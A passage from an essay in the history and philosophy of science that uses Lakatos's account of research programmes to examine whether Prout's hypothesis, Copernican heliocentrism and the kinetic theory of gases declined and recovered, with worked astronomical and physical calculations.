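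For a time, the protyle hypothesis came closer to full success. In 1919 Rutherford reported that alpha particles could knock hydrogen nuclei out of nitrogen, and he soon began calling these nuclei protons, a name he liked partly because it recalled Prout's protyle. Through the 1920s most physicists believed that nuclei consist of protons and electrons. On that view a chlorine-35 atom contained 35 protons and 35 electrons, the same ingredients as 35 hydrogen atoms, as Prout had suggested. In 1932 Soddy said the hypothesis had become the cornerstone of modern theories of the atom. The same year James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which has no charge and almost the same mass as the proton, and physicists soon concluded that a chlorine-35 nucleus contains 17 protons and 18 neutrons.

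## Heliocentrism from Aristarchus to stellar parallax

Heliocentrism, the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, is the recovery that people cite with the most confidence because it turned out to be true, whereas Prout's hypothesis was half true at best. But people often conflate two periods when the theory had little support. Aristarchus of Samos proposed a moving Earth in the third century BC, and hardly anyone worked on the idea until Nicolaus Copernicus, a Polish church canon, published *De revolutionibus* in 1543. Copernican astronomy then had few followers until about 1610, when Galileo Galilei turned a telescope on the planets. The long neglect of the moving Earth was Paul Feyerabend's favourite example of the kind of history that, as he put it in *Against Method*, makes a rationalist cry "anything goes".

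Heliocentrism may not have been a research programme in the eighteen centuries before Copernicus, in which case he had nothing to revive. It certainly was one from 1543 to 1610, but how badly it was doing in those years is open to question.

### Did Aristarchus have a programme?

Aristarchus's own account of the moving Earth is lost. Archimedes, a younger contemporary, summarised it in a few lines: the Sun and the stars stay still, the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle, and the stars are so far away that this circle is like a point in comparison. Aristarchus probably proposed this enormous distance to answer an objection. An observer on a moving Earth sees the stars from different places during the year, so their positions should appear to shift slightly, an effect called annual parallax. Nobody could see a shift, but it would be too small to see if the stars were far enough away.

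In Lakatos's terms, Aristarchus had a hard core and one auxiliary hypothesis to protect it. There is no evidence that he had a positive heuristic, which for an astronomer would have meant giving every planet an orbit, calculating where it should appear on a given night, and correcting the orbit when the planet appeared somewhere else. Astronomers who kept the Earth at rest did all of this. Eudoxus modelled the planets' motions with nested rotating spheres in the fourth century BC, his successors tried off-centre circles and circles that move on other circles, and in about AD 150 Claudius Ptolemy combined such devices in the *Almagest*, which readers could use to calculate a planet's position in any year.

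Lakatos nevertheless placed Aristarchus and Copernicus in one line of research. In a paper written with Elie Zahar for the five-hundredth anniversary of Copernicus's birth, he traced both the Earth-centred and the Sun-centred systems back to Plato's followers, who planned to explain everything in the sky by steady motion in circles. On this account, Copernicus revived Aristarchus's version of that plan. But Ptolemy's predecessors followed the plan too, so sharing it does not show that Aristarchus had a plan for developing a moving Earth.

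Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, found a further difficulty, which he calls the Aristarchus puzzle. Lakatos and Zahar held that Copernicus's theory was better than Ptolemy's in 1543 because of facts that were already well known, and Greek astronomers of Aristarchus's day knew the same facts. If Aristarchus had the same theory, and if scientists accept the better theory unless something outside science prevents them, the Greeks should have accepted heliocentrism. Historians have traditionally held that they ignored it, so at least one of these claims must be wrong.

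Crupi is inclined to give up the traditional history. He follows Lucio Russo, a physicist and historian, who argues that later Greek astronomers, including Seleucus and Hipparchus in the second century BC, took up heliocentrism and developed it, and that it disappeared when astronomical research broke off before Ptolemy. Almost no astronomical texts survive from the period, so Russo looks for traces in later writers who were not scientists, such as the Roman philosopher Seneca, who reports a view that planets only seem to go backwards, as a ship under full sail can seem to stand still. Crupi admits that Russo's position is far from the mainstream. Christián Carman instead denies that Aristarchus had Copernicus's theory, and concludes that "the first Copernican was Copernicus".

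Carman's answer requires fewer assumptions about lost texts. The puzzle can also be solved without any new historical claims. The facts in question all concern the planets, but Greek astronomers had other things to consider, such as the lack of observable stellar parallax and Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things move to the centre of the universe and stay there, so a theory can explain the planets better than its rival and still be worse overall.

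Neither Russo's account nor Carman's describes a recovery from degeneration. On Carman's account there was no programme to degenerate, and on Russo's a healthy programme ended because astronomers stopped working. The idea of a moving Earth could survive without anyone working on it. Copernicus read about its ancient supporters in Plutarch, whose books copyists had preserved for other reasons.

### What follows from moving the Earth

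The planets usually drift eastwards against the stars, but each one periodically stops, moves back westwards for a few weeks or months, and then resumes its course. Astronomers call this westward movement retrograde motion. Ptolemy accounted for it by putting each planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round the Earth on a larger circle. When the planet moves backwards on the small circle faster than the large one carries it forwards, it appears to reverse. Ptolemy had to choose the size and speed of each epicycle to fit existing observations.

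Copernicus's model explains retrograde motion without epicycles. The Earth moves faster than Mars on a smaller circle, and as it overtakes, Mars seems to slip back, as a slower car does when seen from the one passing it. The Earth can overtake an outer planet only by passing between that planet and the Sun. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn should therefore appear to go backwards only when they are opposite the Sun in the sky, and they do. They are also closest to the Earth then, which explains why they are brightest at that time.

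Venus never appears more than about 47 degrees from the Sun, and Mercury never more than about 28. To ensure this, Ptolemy stipulated that the centres of their epicycles stay in line with the Sun. In Copernicus's system, it follows from their orbits being smaller than the Earth's. The greatest angle also gives the size of the planet's orbit relative to the Earth's, because the line of sight is then tangent to the planet's orbit. For Venus, an angle of 46 degrees gives an orbit sin 46° = 0.72 times as wide as the Earth's.

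Astronomers can observe how often a planet goes backwards, but they have to calculate how long it takes to go round the Sun. Suppose an outer planet takes *T* years. In one year the Earth completes one circuit and the planet 1/*T*, so the Earth gains 1 − 1/*T* of a circuit. The Earth overtakes the planet each time it gains a whole circuit, so if that happens every *t* years, 1/*t* = 1 − 1/*T*. An inner planet gains on the Earth instead, so for Mercury and Venus 1/*t* = 1/*T* − 1. Mars goes backwards every 780 days, or 2.135 years, which gives 1/*T* = 1 − 0.468 = 0.532 and a period of 1.88 years.

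| Planet | Days between retrograde motions | Years to go round the Sun | Copernicus's distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 116 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Venus | 584 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Earth | | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 780 | 1.88 | 1.52 |
| Jupiter | 399 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Saturn | 378 | 29.5 | 9.2 |

The numbers in the second column follow no obvious order, but the periods and distances derived with their help increase together, with the Earth's between those of Venus and Mars. Ptolemy's theory gave only the directions of the planets, so he needed further assumptions to get their distances. In his system, Mercury, Venus and the Sun all took about the same time to go round the Earth.

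### No gain in accuracy

Copernicus's theory did not make predictions noticeably better. Ptolemy's position for Mars was sometimes wrong by almost 5 degrees, nearly ten times the width of the full Moon, and Copernicus's was nearly as bad. In 1551 Erasmus Reinhold, a mathematician at Wittenberg, published the Prutenic Tables, calculated from Copernicus's theory. *Lakatos, Parameter Determination, and the End of Infallibilism*, a chapter that criticises Lakatos, points out that the medieval Alfonsine Tables, which were based on Ptolemy, were often as accurate or more so, and that the new tables were only slightly better overall.

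Copernicus gained little because he kept the old assumption of steady circular motion. He disliked Ptolemy's equant, an off-centre point from which a planet's motion looks steady although its speed along the circle varies. He replaced it with extra small epicycles and ended up with about as many circles as Ptolemy. He did not cut their number from eighty to thirty-four, as is often claimed. He also had to centre his system on an empty point near the Sun. Planets move in ellipses, faster when they are nearer the Sun, and a few steady circles cannot reproduce this well.

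Reinhold and his colleagues at Wittenberg used Copernicus's models for calculation but continued to believe that the Earth stands still. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, puts the number of identifiable Copernicans later in the century at perhaps fifteen.

### The size of the stars

Copernicans also faced a strong objection from Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the age. At his observatory on the Danish island of Hven, he could fix a star's position to within about an arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, and he found no parallax. If Copernicus was right, the stars had to be so far away that their yearly shift was too small for Tycho to detect.

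In six months the Earth moves to the opposite side of its orbit, 2 astronomical units away (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). An arcminute is 1/3,438 of a radian, so a shift of one arcminute over that baseline gives a minimum distance of 2 × 3,438, or about 6,900 units. Tycho pointed out that this is some seven hundred times the distance to Saturn.

Tycho had also measured how wide the stars look. Bright stars seem bigger than faint ones to the naked eye, and he gave a star of middling brightness a width of one arcminute. At a distance of 6,900 units, an object that looks one arcminute wide is 2 units across, as wide as the Earth's orbit. He made this argument in a 1589 letter to Christoph Rothmann, a German Copernican, and added that the brightest stars, at two or three arcminutes, would be bigger still. Graney (2023), in *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus*, quotes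 the letter and shows how closely it follows Ptolemy, who had used the same reasoning to calculate that a bright star was more than four times as wide as the Earth. If the Earth moves, the calculation uses the width of its orbit instead of the width of the Earth.

By Tycho's figures, if the Earth orbited the Sun, even the faintest visible star would be over seventy times as wide as the Sun. If the Earth stood still, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, and the brightest would be slightly smaller than the Sun.

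The distance cancels out of the argument. A star's width divided by the width of the Earth's orbit equals the star's apparent width divided by its parallax, so any star that looks wider than its yearly shift must be wider than the orbit. Early telescopes therefore did not settle the matter. They showed stars as disks much narrower than the ones Tycho had measured, but astronomers could now also detect a smaller shift, and they still found none. Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer, measured disks about a sixth as wide as Tycho's, allowed a parallax a sixth as large, and calculated essentially the same giant sizes for the stars. In 1651 he reviewed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus. According to Graney (2019), in *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler*, he considered the star-size argument one of the few decisive ones.

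Copernicus had said only that the stars are immensely high. Rothmann asked Tycho what was absurd about a star as wide as the Earth's orbit, since a greater king deserves a larger palace. Thomas Digges in England and Philips Lansbergen in the Netherlands also presented the giant stars as a display of God's majesty. Tycho answered that nature keeps things in proportion to one another, however great its maker, and he later said that he had talked Rothmann out of Copernicanism. Riccioli conceded that nobody could refute the appeal to God's power, but he thought it could not satisfy "the more prudent men". He was right, because stars of any size would be compatible with divine power, which makes the appeal ad hoc₁ in Lakatos's classification.

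Johannes Kepler, the German astronomer who did most to improve the Copernican system, had a better answer in 1606. He calculated that if the heavens turn round the Earth every day, Saturn must travel more than two million miles an hour, whereas in Copernicus's system it travels about 300. He found a huge object at rest easier to believe in than a small one moving that fast. Both sides therefore had to accept something hard to believe, but the argument still left Copernicans with giant stars, and Kepler did not want to avoid them. He concluded that Sirius is larger than the whole planetary system, and he used the difference in size between the stars and the Sun to argue against Giordano Bruno, who had held that the stars are other suns.

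Galileo tried to show that the stars were smaller than Tycho had thought. In 1624 he replied to Francesco Ingoli, whose 1616 essay had used Tycho's objection and, Galileo believed, had influenced the Church's decision against Copernicus. Graney and Grayson (2010) recount in *On the telescopic disks of stars* that Galileo measured an average star with his telescope and found that the Sun appeared 500 times as wide. If such a star is really the size of the Sun, it must be 500 times as far away as the Sun. Its shift would then be 2/500 of a radian, almost 14 arcminutes, which Tycho could not have missed.

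Rothmann, Kepler and Galileo all assumed that the disk an astronomer sees is the body of the star. This assumption behind their measurements was wrong, much as the chemists' idea of a pure element was wrong in the case of chlorine. Ingoli, who opposed heliocentrism, had wondered whether the fixed stars might not "operate" on the Earth as other heavenly bodies do. Kepler dismissed the idea, which Graney calls a lucky guess.

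The evidence against the disks built up slowly. Jeremiah Horrocks noticed that stars go out all at once when the Moon passes in front of them. In 1659 Christiaan Huygens reported that a star shrinks to a point when the astronomer looks at it through smoked glass. Robert Hooke, who had observed a star in full daylight, reported in 1674 that it looked so small that it need be no larger than the Sun, which he presented as an answer to Riccioli. Some astronomers still believed in the disks. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, thought the soot on Huygens's glass merely let through thinner rays, and in 1717 Jacques Cassini still gave Sirius a width of 5 arcseconds. In 1720 Edmund Halley repeated Horrocks's point, arguing that a disk 4 arcseconds wide would take several seconds to disappear behind the Moon, yet Aldebaran vanishes in an instant.

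George Airy explained the disks in 1835, using the wave theory of light. Light that passes through a round opening spreads into a bright spot surrounded by faint rings, and the narrower the opening, the wider the spot. For a telescope whose opening has a radius of *a* inches, Airy found that the visible spot of a bright star has a radius of about 1.97/*a* arcseconds. Cassini had narrowed his telescope's opening to 1.5 inches, so *a* was 0.75 and the spot should have been 2 × 1.97 ÷ 0.75 = 5.3 arcseconds wide. The disk he measured was an effect of his telescope, and the true apparent width of Sirius is about 0.006 arcseconds.

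Huygens and Hooke were Copernicans removing an objection to their own theory, whereas the answer to the objection against Prout's hypothesis came from people working on something else.

### Can a well-known fact count as a prediction?

The objection was sound by the standards of 1589, so it matters what Copernicans could offer in reply. By Lakatos's original definition of a novel fact, they had none until Galileo saw Venus go through phases at the end of 1610, which Lakatos dated to 1616. Lakatos found this result unwelcome because Kepler and Galileo had both become Copernicans before 1600, and their choice would then look like a matter of taste.

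Zahar had already proposed a different idea of novelty. *On Novel Facts* recounts that in 1973 he accused Lakatos of wavering between insisting on new facts and giving credit for new explanations of old ones. On Zahar's view, a fact is novel for a theory if the scientist did not design the theory to explain it, no matter when the fact was discovered. The drift in Mercury's orbit was an old puzzle, but it is novel for Einstein's theory of gravity because it played no part in the theory's design. This is stricter than Lakatos's earlier willingness to count a reinterpreted fact as a new one, because a theory gets no credit for a fact that its author built into it.

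Lakatos and Zahar applied this to Copernicus. They claimed that retrograde motion, the limited distance of Mercury and Venus from the Sun, and the increase in the planets' periods with distance all follow from his basic model, whereas Ptolemy had to build them into his. To illustrate this, they imagined two astronomers living under skies so cloudy that nobody has ever seen a planet move backwards. Both assume simple circular orbits, but one puts the Sun at the centre and the other the Earth. When reports of retrograde motion arrive from the Mediterranean, they dramatically confirm the Sun-centred model and force the other astronomer to modify the Earth-centred one. Lakatos and Zahar concluded that Kepler and Galileo had good objective reasons for choosing heliocentrism, and that the programme had been progressive from the start.

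Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that this is fiction, and that real history gives a different result. Retrograde motion was the central problem of Western astronomy, and Copernicus certainly meant his theory to explain it, so by Zahar's criterion it is not novel. The story's Earth-centred astronomer, who uses plain circles, resembles Eudoxus more than Ptolemy, whose theory already gave retrograde motion. Tycho does not appear in the story. Thomason also pointed out that Zahar's criterion requires us to know who founded a programme and what the founder had in mind. That is a problem if the founder was Aristarchus, because we know almost nothing about his intentions.

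*Lakatos, Parameter Determination, and the End of Infallibilism* corrects the story by adding an astronomer like Tycho, who hears about retrograde motion but has also spent six months looking for parallax and found none, as expected if the Earth is at rest. If a fact supports any theory that could have predicted it in advance, the missing parallax supports a resting Earth as much as retrograde motion supports a moving one. The chapter concludes that astronomers of the time had good reasons not to accept Copernicus's theory, but that it would have been irrational not to pursue it.

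Crupi revives Lakatos and Zahar's view by leaving out what Copernicus had in mind. On his criterion, a fact strongly supports a theory if it can be derived from the theory's core claims together with some other, independent observation, but not from either alone. For example, Venus passes the Sun in the sky about every 292 days. In Copernicus's system an outer planet does so at intervals of more than a year, so Venus must be an inner planet, and an inner planet can never appear opposite the Sun. Astronomers had long known that Venus never does. Copernicus's core claims therefore connect two otherwise unrelated observations. Ptolemy's core claims, that the Earth is at rest and the planets circle it in some combination of circles, do not. His finished system fits both observations, but only because he chose its details to fit.

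Crupi lists nine such facts. For example, Saturn goes backwards more often than Jupiter, and Jupiter more often than Mars, while Mars makes the longest backward loop of the three and Saturn the shortest. Thomason had accepted that the lengths of the loops were novel for Copernicus even on Zahar's criterion. Crupi also argues that Kepler saw the point. The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius had written in 1581 that a clever person can always find false premises that lead to a known conclusion. In 1596 Kepler wrote, in what reads like a direct answer, that someone who places the Sun at the centre can "infer one phenomenon from another".

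This is an improvement because it settles the question by logic and makes Copernicus's private aims irrelevant. Its weak point is its treatment of Tycho's system, published in 1588, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Crupi treats this system as a minor variant of Ptolemy's because each planet follows the same path round the Earth in both. But "the planets circle the Sun" is surely part of Tycho's core. If so, Tycho can derive most of the nine facts about as easily as Copernicus, because the Sun, the Earth and the planets have the same relative positions in both their systems.

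Copernicus keeps one advantage over Tycho. His Earth is a planet, so its period and distance must both fall between those of Venus and Mars, and they do. In Tycho's system, it is a coincidence that the Sun's orbit has the size and period that would suit a planet in that gap. The nine facts are therefore strong evidence against Ptolemy but rather weak evidence against Tycho, who could cite the missing parallax, the size of the stars and the physics of the day against Copernicus.

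### How the programme came back

Kepler began working with Tycho in 1600 and inherited his observations. He could not fit Tycho's positions for Mars with any combination of circles, and in 1609 he announced that the planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The tables he later built on such orbits gave Copernicans far more accurate predictions than any earlier tables. Kepler forecast that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi observed the transit from Paris.

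Galileo's observation of Venus counted against Ptolemy's system, in which Venus stays on the near side of the Sun and should never appear as a nearly full disk. It was compatible with Tycho's system, in which Venus circles the Sun. Tycho's system lasted until Newton's physics ruled it out. In the *Principia* (1687), two bodies revolve round their common centre of gravity, and the Sun is so much heavier than the Earth that this point lies inside the Sun.

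Direct signs of the Earth's motion came later. James Bradley was looking for parallax when he found that every star traces a small yearly loop about 40 arcseconds wide. In 1728 he explained it as aberration, in which starlight seems to come from slightly ahead of the moving Earth, much as vertical rain slants into the face of someone running. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni, which shifts by about 0.6 arcseconds as the Earth crosses its orbit, a hundredth of the smallest shift Tycho could have detected. Copernicus had explained the missing parallax by the immense distance of the stars. His explanation had been ad hoc₂ for 295 years, because it implied a tiny shift that every search had failed to find. By 1838 hardly anyone cared about this failure. Lakatos used the long delay against Popper, since on a strict reading of Popper's view astronomers had no rational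 grounds for accepting the Earth's motion before 1838.

"Degenerating" fits some parts of this history better than others. It fits the defence of giant stars by appeal to God, and the detailed planetary models in *De revolutionibus*, which added circles to reproduce what Ptolemy could already calculate. Lakatos and Zahar themselves say that the programme stalled with these models, and that Kepler and Galileo went back to the rough model of the *Commentariolus*, which Copernicus had sketched decades earlier.

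Between 1543 and 1610, heliocentrism as a whole fits Lakatos's category of a young programme that deserves shelter "for a while", not that of a degenerating one. It had no confirmed new prediction in that period, but it had no earlier success to decline from either, and neither Ptolemy's followers nor Tycho predicted anything new about the planets that would have put it further behind. If Crupi is right about the nine facts, it was also ahead of Ptolemy on the planets from the start.

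Lakatos and Zahar thought the programme that recovered was no longer Copernicus's, because Kepler's ellipses broke the rule of uniform circular motion. They described Kepler as abandoning Copernicus's programme while keeping its hard core. Yet Lakatos had allowed elsewhere that a "creative shift" in the positive heuristic can rescue a stalled programme, and it is hard to think of a clearer example than Kepler's. If a programme remains the same as long as it keeps its hard core, then Copernicus's programme did make progress again because a convinced supporter refused to give it up.

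Kepler's loyalty to heliocentrism would not have been enough by itself to revive it. The fifteen or so Copernicans of Tycho's time used almost none of their contemporaries' resources, and most of them did not try to improve the planetary models. The expensive part of the work was two decades of precise measurement on Hven, which the Danish crown had funded for Tycho, who thought the Earth stood still.

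## Atoms and the kinetic theory of gases

The kinetic theory holds that a gas consists of molecules moving about in mostly empty space, and that heat is the energy of their motion. In the 1860s and 1870s its supporters made surprising predictions that experimenters confirmed. Then progress slowed, and in the 1890s several leading scientists rejected the theory. Most of its opponents conceded between 1905 and 1913. This history is much closer to the pattern that the argument for patience needs than anything in the history of Prout's hypothesis or of heliocentrism. Copernican astronomy, for example, had no success before Galileo from which it could decline.

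The name "atomism" covers at least three theories with different hard cores, and only the kinetic theory stalled and recovered in this way. People often tell its story as the triumph of atomism in general, an idea more than two thousand years old.

### Democritus, Dalton and Maxwell

Democritus and other Greek philosophers held that everything consists of tiny, unchangeable particles moving in a void. They thought the particles had only shape, size and motion, and that all other properties of matter, such as colour and heat, came from how the particles moved and fit together. Robert Boyle and others revived this view in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, they supported it mostly by general argument. Boyle thought that shape, size and motion were the only basic properties anyone could clearly understand,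 and he cited locks and clocks as things that work by shape and size alone. But a key must also be rigid, and a clock needs an elastic spring or a heavy pendulum bob. Rigidity, elasticity and weight were among the properties atomists had to explain. Boyle's atomism made no predictions that an experimenter could check.

The English chemist John Dalton connected atoms with measurement in 1808 by proposing that each element has its own kind of atom, with its own weight, and that atoms of different elements join in small fixed numbers. If so, when two elements form more than one compound, the weights of one that combine with a fixed weight of the other must be in a ratio of small whole numbers. For example, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and with 32 grams in carbon dioxide. Dalton predicted this rule, and other chemists soon confirmed it.

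After that, chemists found little more to test in Dalton's atomic theory. Berzelius pointed out that a formula such as H₂O can be read without reference to atoms, as meaning that water contains two standard portions of hydrogen for each portion of oxygen. The philosopher of science Alan Chalmers, in *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science*, found that Dalton's own later volumes support Berzelius's point, since for each substance Dalton described the chemistry and only then suggested how many atoms it contained.

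Dalton also had a theory of gases, but it was incompatible with the kinetic theory. He thought gas particles were stationary and packed together, each surrounded by an atmosphere of caloric, the fluid that many scientists then thought heat was made of. He also believed that atoms of the same element repel one another, so two oxygen atoms could not form a molecule. In the kinetic theory, gas particles are far apart and move rapidly, and oxygen consists of pairs of atoms.

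When Lakatos used this episode, he wrote about "the kinetic theory of heat". Despite its title, *Atomism versus thermodynamics*, Peter Clark's chapter in *Method and Appraisal in the Physical Sciences* is also about the kinetic theory and its rival. Neither Lakatos nor Clark claimed that Democritus or Dalton had a programme that degenerated and recovered.

### Avogadro's hypothesis

In 1811 the Italian physicist Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of any two gases at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. If he was right, chemists could compare the weights of molecules by weighing equal volumes of gas. Most chemists adopted the idea only after 1860, so it often serves as an example of a neglected truth.

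Chemists had reasons for being slow to accept Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. Two litres of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two litres of steam. If the hypothesis is true, each oxygen molecule must supply two molecules of steam, so it must contain at least two atoms. But Dalton thought that like atoms repel each other, and Berzelius thought that atoms combine because they carry opposite electric charges. Both theories ruled out a molecule made of identical atoms.

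Many chemists nevertheless assumed some form of the hypothesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they could not make it work. Dumas, who later revived Prout's hypothesis, weighed the vapours of several elements. Assuming that every molecule of an element contains two atoms, he got an atomic weight for mercury that was half what other evidence suggested, and one for sulphur that was three times too high. These values were wrong because mercury vapour consists of single atoms and sulphur vapour, at the temperatures he used, mostly of groups of six. Nobody in the 1830s had an independent way to find this out.

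Organic chemists supplied one over the next three decades. The simplest formula for acetic acid, for example, is CH₂O, but chemists found they could replace its hydrogen with chlorine in four different ways, so they doubled the formula to C₂H₄O₂. By 1860, many such results had fixed the formulas of most well-known compounds.

Stanislao Cannizzaro, a Sicilian chemist, then showed how to use Avogadro's hypothesis without guessing how many atoms a molecule contains. He published the method in 1858, and some of the chemists who met at Karlsruhe in 1860 took home copies of his pamphlet. A chemist weighs equal volumes of many gases containing the same element, which gives the weights of their molecules, and then works out how much of each weight is due to that element. For carbon, on a scale where the hydrogen molecule weighs 2, the results are:

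| Gas | Weight of one molecule | Weight of carbon in it |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | 16 | 12 |
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 12 |
| Carbon dioxide | 44 | 12 |
| Ethylene | 28 | 24 |

The carbon in a molecule always weighs 12 or a multiple of 12, so a carbon atom probably weighs 12. But Avogadro's hypothesis was a single assumption about gases, not a research programme, and there had been real evidence against it. It recovered largely because organic chemists, many of whom used the wrong atomic weights, had made progress without it.

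### Molecules in motion

Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, derived the pressure of a gas from the motion of its particles in 1738. Suppose that a particle of mass *m* bounces back and forth at speed *u* between two opposite walls of a cubic box whose sides have length *L*. It strikes one of these walls every 2*L*/*u* seconds and gives it a push of 2*mu* each time, so the average force is *mu*²/*L*. Dividing by the area of the wall, *L*², gives a pressure of *mu*²/*V*, where *V* is the volume of the box. If there are *n* particles moving in all directions with an average squared speed *v*², a third of this counts towards each pair of walls. The pressure *P* is then given by

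*PV* = ⅓*nmv*².

Halving the volume therefore doubles the pressure, which is Boyle's law. If temperature is proportional to the particles' average energy of motion, ½*mv*², the pressure also rises with temperature, as experimenters found. Avogadro's hypothesis also follows, because two gases with the same pressure, volume and temperature have the same *PV* and *mv*², and so the same number of particles, *n*.

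For more than a century, few people took an interest in the kinetic theory. Brush's *History of the Kinetic Theory of Gases* (2004) describes how two British outsiders developed their own versions. John Herapath sent his to the Royal Society in 1820. Humphry Davy, who became its president soon afterwards, disliked it, partly because it implied a lowest possible temperature. Herapath published elsewhere and convinced few readers. He also wrongly made temperature proportional to *mv* instead of *mv*², which is inconsistent with Avogadro's hypothesis.

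John James Waterston, who taught naval cadets in Bombay, used *mv*² and sent the Royal Society a long paper in 1845. The referees rejected it, and the Society's rules let it keep the manuscript, of which Waterston had no copy. Lord Rayleigh found the paper in the archives in 1891, long after others had rebuilt the theory. The theory was dormant in these years, not degenerating, and Waterston's paper did nothing to revive it.

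Rudolf Clausius, a German physicist, took up the idea in 1857, when most physicists accepted that heat is a form of energy. He calculated that molecules travel at several hundred metres a second, which raised an objection. If ammonia molecules move that fast, people at the back of a lecture room should smell an open bottle almost at once, but it takes minutes. Clausius answered that a molecule constantly collides with others and changes direction, so it crosses the room slowly. He called the average distance between collisions the mean free path. Chalmers (2009) remarks in *Thermodynamics and the Kinetic Theory* that Clausius had to choose the size of his molecules to fit the known rates of diffusion, so these rates did not yet support the theory.

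James Clerk Maxwell first worked on the theory "as an exercise in mechanics", as he told a colleague in 1859, and thought experiments might well refute it. He assumed that the molecules' speeds vary randomly about an average, and worked out how strongly a gas resists an object moving through it. This resistance depends on the gas's viscosity, which arises because molecules carry momentum away from the object. The viscosity is roughly a third of the density multiplied by the average speed and the mean free path. If the density falls by half, half as many molecules carry momentum away, but each travels twice as far before it collides. These changes cancel, so a pendulum should meet as much resistance in thin air as in dense air, until the air is so thin that molecules cross the whole vessel without colliding.

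Maxwell's kinetic theory predicted that a gas's viscosity does not depend on its density. This surprised Maxwell, and the only experiment he knew of seemed to contradict it. In the 1860s he and his wife Katherine timed discs swinging in air at different pressures and found that the prediction was right. It was a novel fact by Lakatos's strictest definition, because the rival theory, in which a gas consists of stationary particles pushing one another apart, implied that a denser gas should resist motion more.

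In 1865 the Austrian physicist Josef Loschmidt used the kinetic theory to estimate the size of a molecule. He combined the mean free path, which depends on the number of molecules in a given volume of gas times the square of their width, with the volume of that gas once condensed to a liquid, which depends on their number times the cube of their width. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals, in the Netherlands, allowed for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, and obtained an equation that described carbon dioxide well even near the point where it turns liquid. The equation also gave an estimate of molecular size of the same order of magnitude as Loschmidt's.

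### Specific heats

The specific heat of a gas is the heat needed to warm a given quantity of it by one degree. It is larger at constant pressure than at constant volume, because a gas that can expand uses some of the heat to push back its surroundings. The kinetic theory predicts the ratio of the two.

According to the theory, collisions share energy equally, on average, among all the independent ways a molecule can store it. This principle is called equipartition. A molecule can always move in three directions, and it may also rotate about up to three axes and vibrate. If it has *f* ways to store energy, warming a standard quantity of gas by one degree at constant volume takes *f*/2 units of heat, where the unit is the gas constant. Letting the gas expand at constant pressure takes one more unit. The ratio of the heat needed at constant pressure to that needed at constant volume is therefore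 (*f*/2 + 1) ÷ (*f*/2), or 1 + 2/*f*.

| Ways of storing energy (*f*) | Predicted ratio | What the molecule does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | moves without rotating |
| 5 | 1.40 | also rotates about two axes |
| 6 | 1.33 | also rotates about three axes |
| 7 | 1.29 | rotates about two axes and vibrates in one way |
| 100 | 1.02 | vibrates in very many ways |

A molecule that moves freely and rotates like any solid object has six ways of storing energy, but the measured ratio of specific heats for common gases such as oxygen and nitrogen was about 1.41, which is too high for six. *Revival of Kinetic Theory by Clausius*, a history of this period, gives a value of 1.421, which implies that movement from place to place accounts for 0.6315 of a molecule's energy. This share should be 3/*f*, where *f* is the number of ways of storing energy. That would make *f* 4.75, but it must be a whole number.

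Barberousse points out in *A case of irrationality?* that Maxwell acknowledged the conflict when he published his first paper on the theory in 1860, and that he and the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann kept developing the theory anyway. They were protecting its hard core, as Lakatos thought scientists should, but Maxwell never played down the difficulty.

In 1876 August Kundt and Emil Warburg measured the ratio of specific heats for mercury vapour, whose molecules are single atoms. They found 1.67, the value kinetic theory predicts for a molecule with three ways of storing energy. Boltzmann and the English physicist Robert Bosanquet independently proposed that atoms are perfectly smooth spheres, which collisions cannot set spinning. Collisions could make a molecule of two such atoms tumble end over end in two directions, but could not make it spin about the line joining them. Together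 with its three directions of travel, this gives the molecule five ways of storing energy and a ratio of 1.40.

The proposal fits both numbers, and it was not ad hoc₁, since it also applies to gases that were then untested. When Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered argon in the 1890s, they measured its ratio, found it close to 1.67 and correctly inferred that argon's molecules are single atoms. But hot gases give off light of many sharply defined colours, and physicists thought that molecules must vibrate in many ways to produce it. By equipartition, each vibration should take a share of the energy, and the ratio should then fall towards 1. Maxwell warned in 1877 that the measurements might force physicists to abandon all their hypotheses and leave them in a state of "thoroughly conscious ignorance".

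### Irreversibility

Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones, and a gas released in the corner of a room spreads out and never gathers there again. The second law of thermodynamics states that entropy, which increases in all such processes, never decreases in an isolated system. But Newton's laws have no preferred direction in time. Under them, if every molecule in the room reversed its velocity at the same moment, the gas would retrace its path into the corner. Loschmidt raised this objection to Boltzmann in 1876.

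Ernst Zermelo, then Planck's assistant, raised another objection in 1896. Henri Poincaré had proved that a mechanical system confined to a limited space will eventually return almost exactly to its starting point, so the entropy of a gas cannot increase for ever if the gas is such a system.

Boltzmann answered both objections with probabilities. Gas molecules have vastly more ways to be spread through a room than to be gathered in one corner. The chance that 20 molecules moving at random will all be in the left half of a box is about one in a million, and for 100 molecules it is about one in 10³⁰. A cubic centimetre of air contains nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so the chance of finding them all in the left half is one in a number with about 8 × 10¹⁸ digits. The gas could return to its corner, but this is so improbable that nobody will ever see it happen.

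Chalmers argues that this answer was not ad hoc, because the theory had included random motion since Maxwell's first paper. But it made the second law overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. Physicists who relied on the law every day saw no reason to weaken it, and nobody in the nineteenth century had evidence of an exception.

### Thermodynamics as a rival

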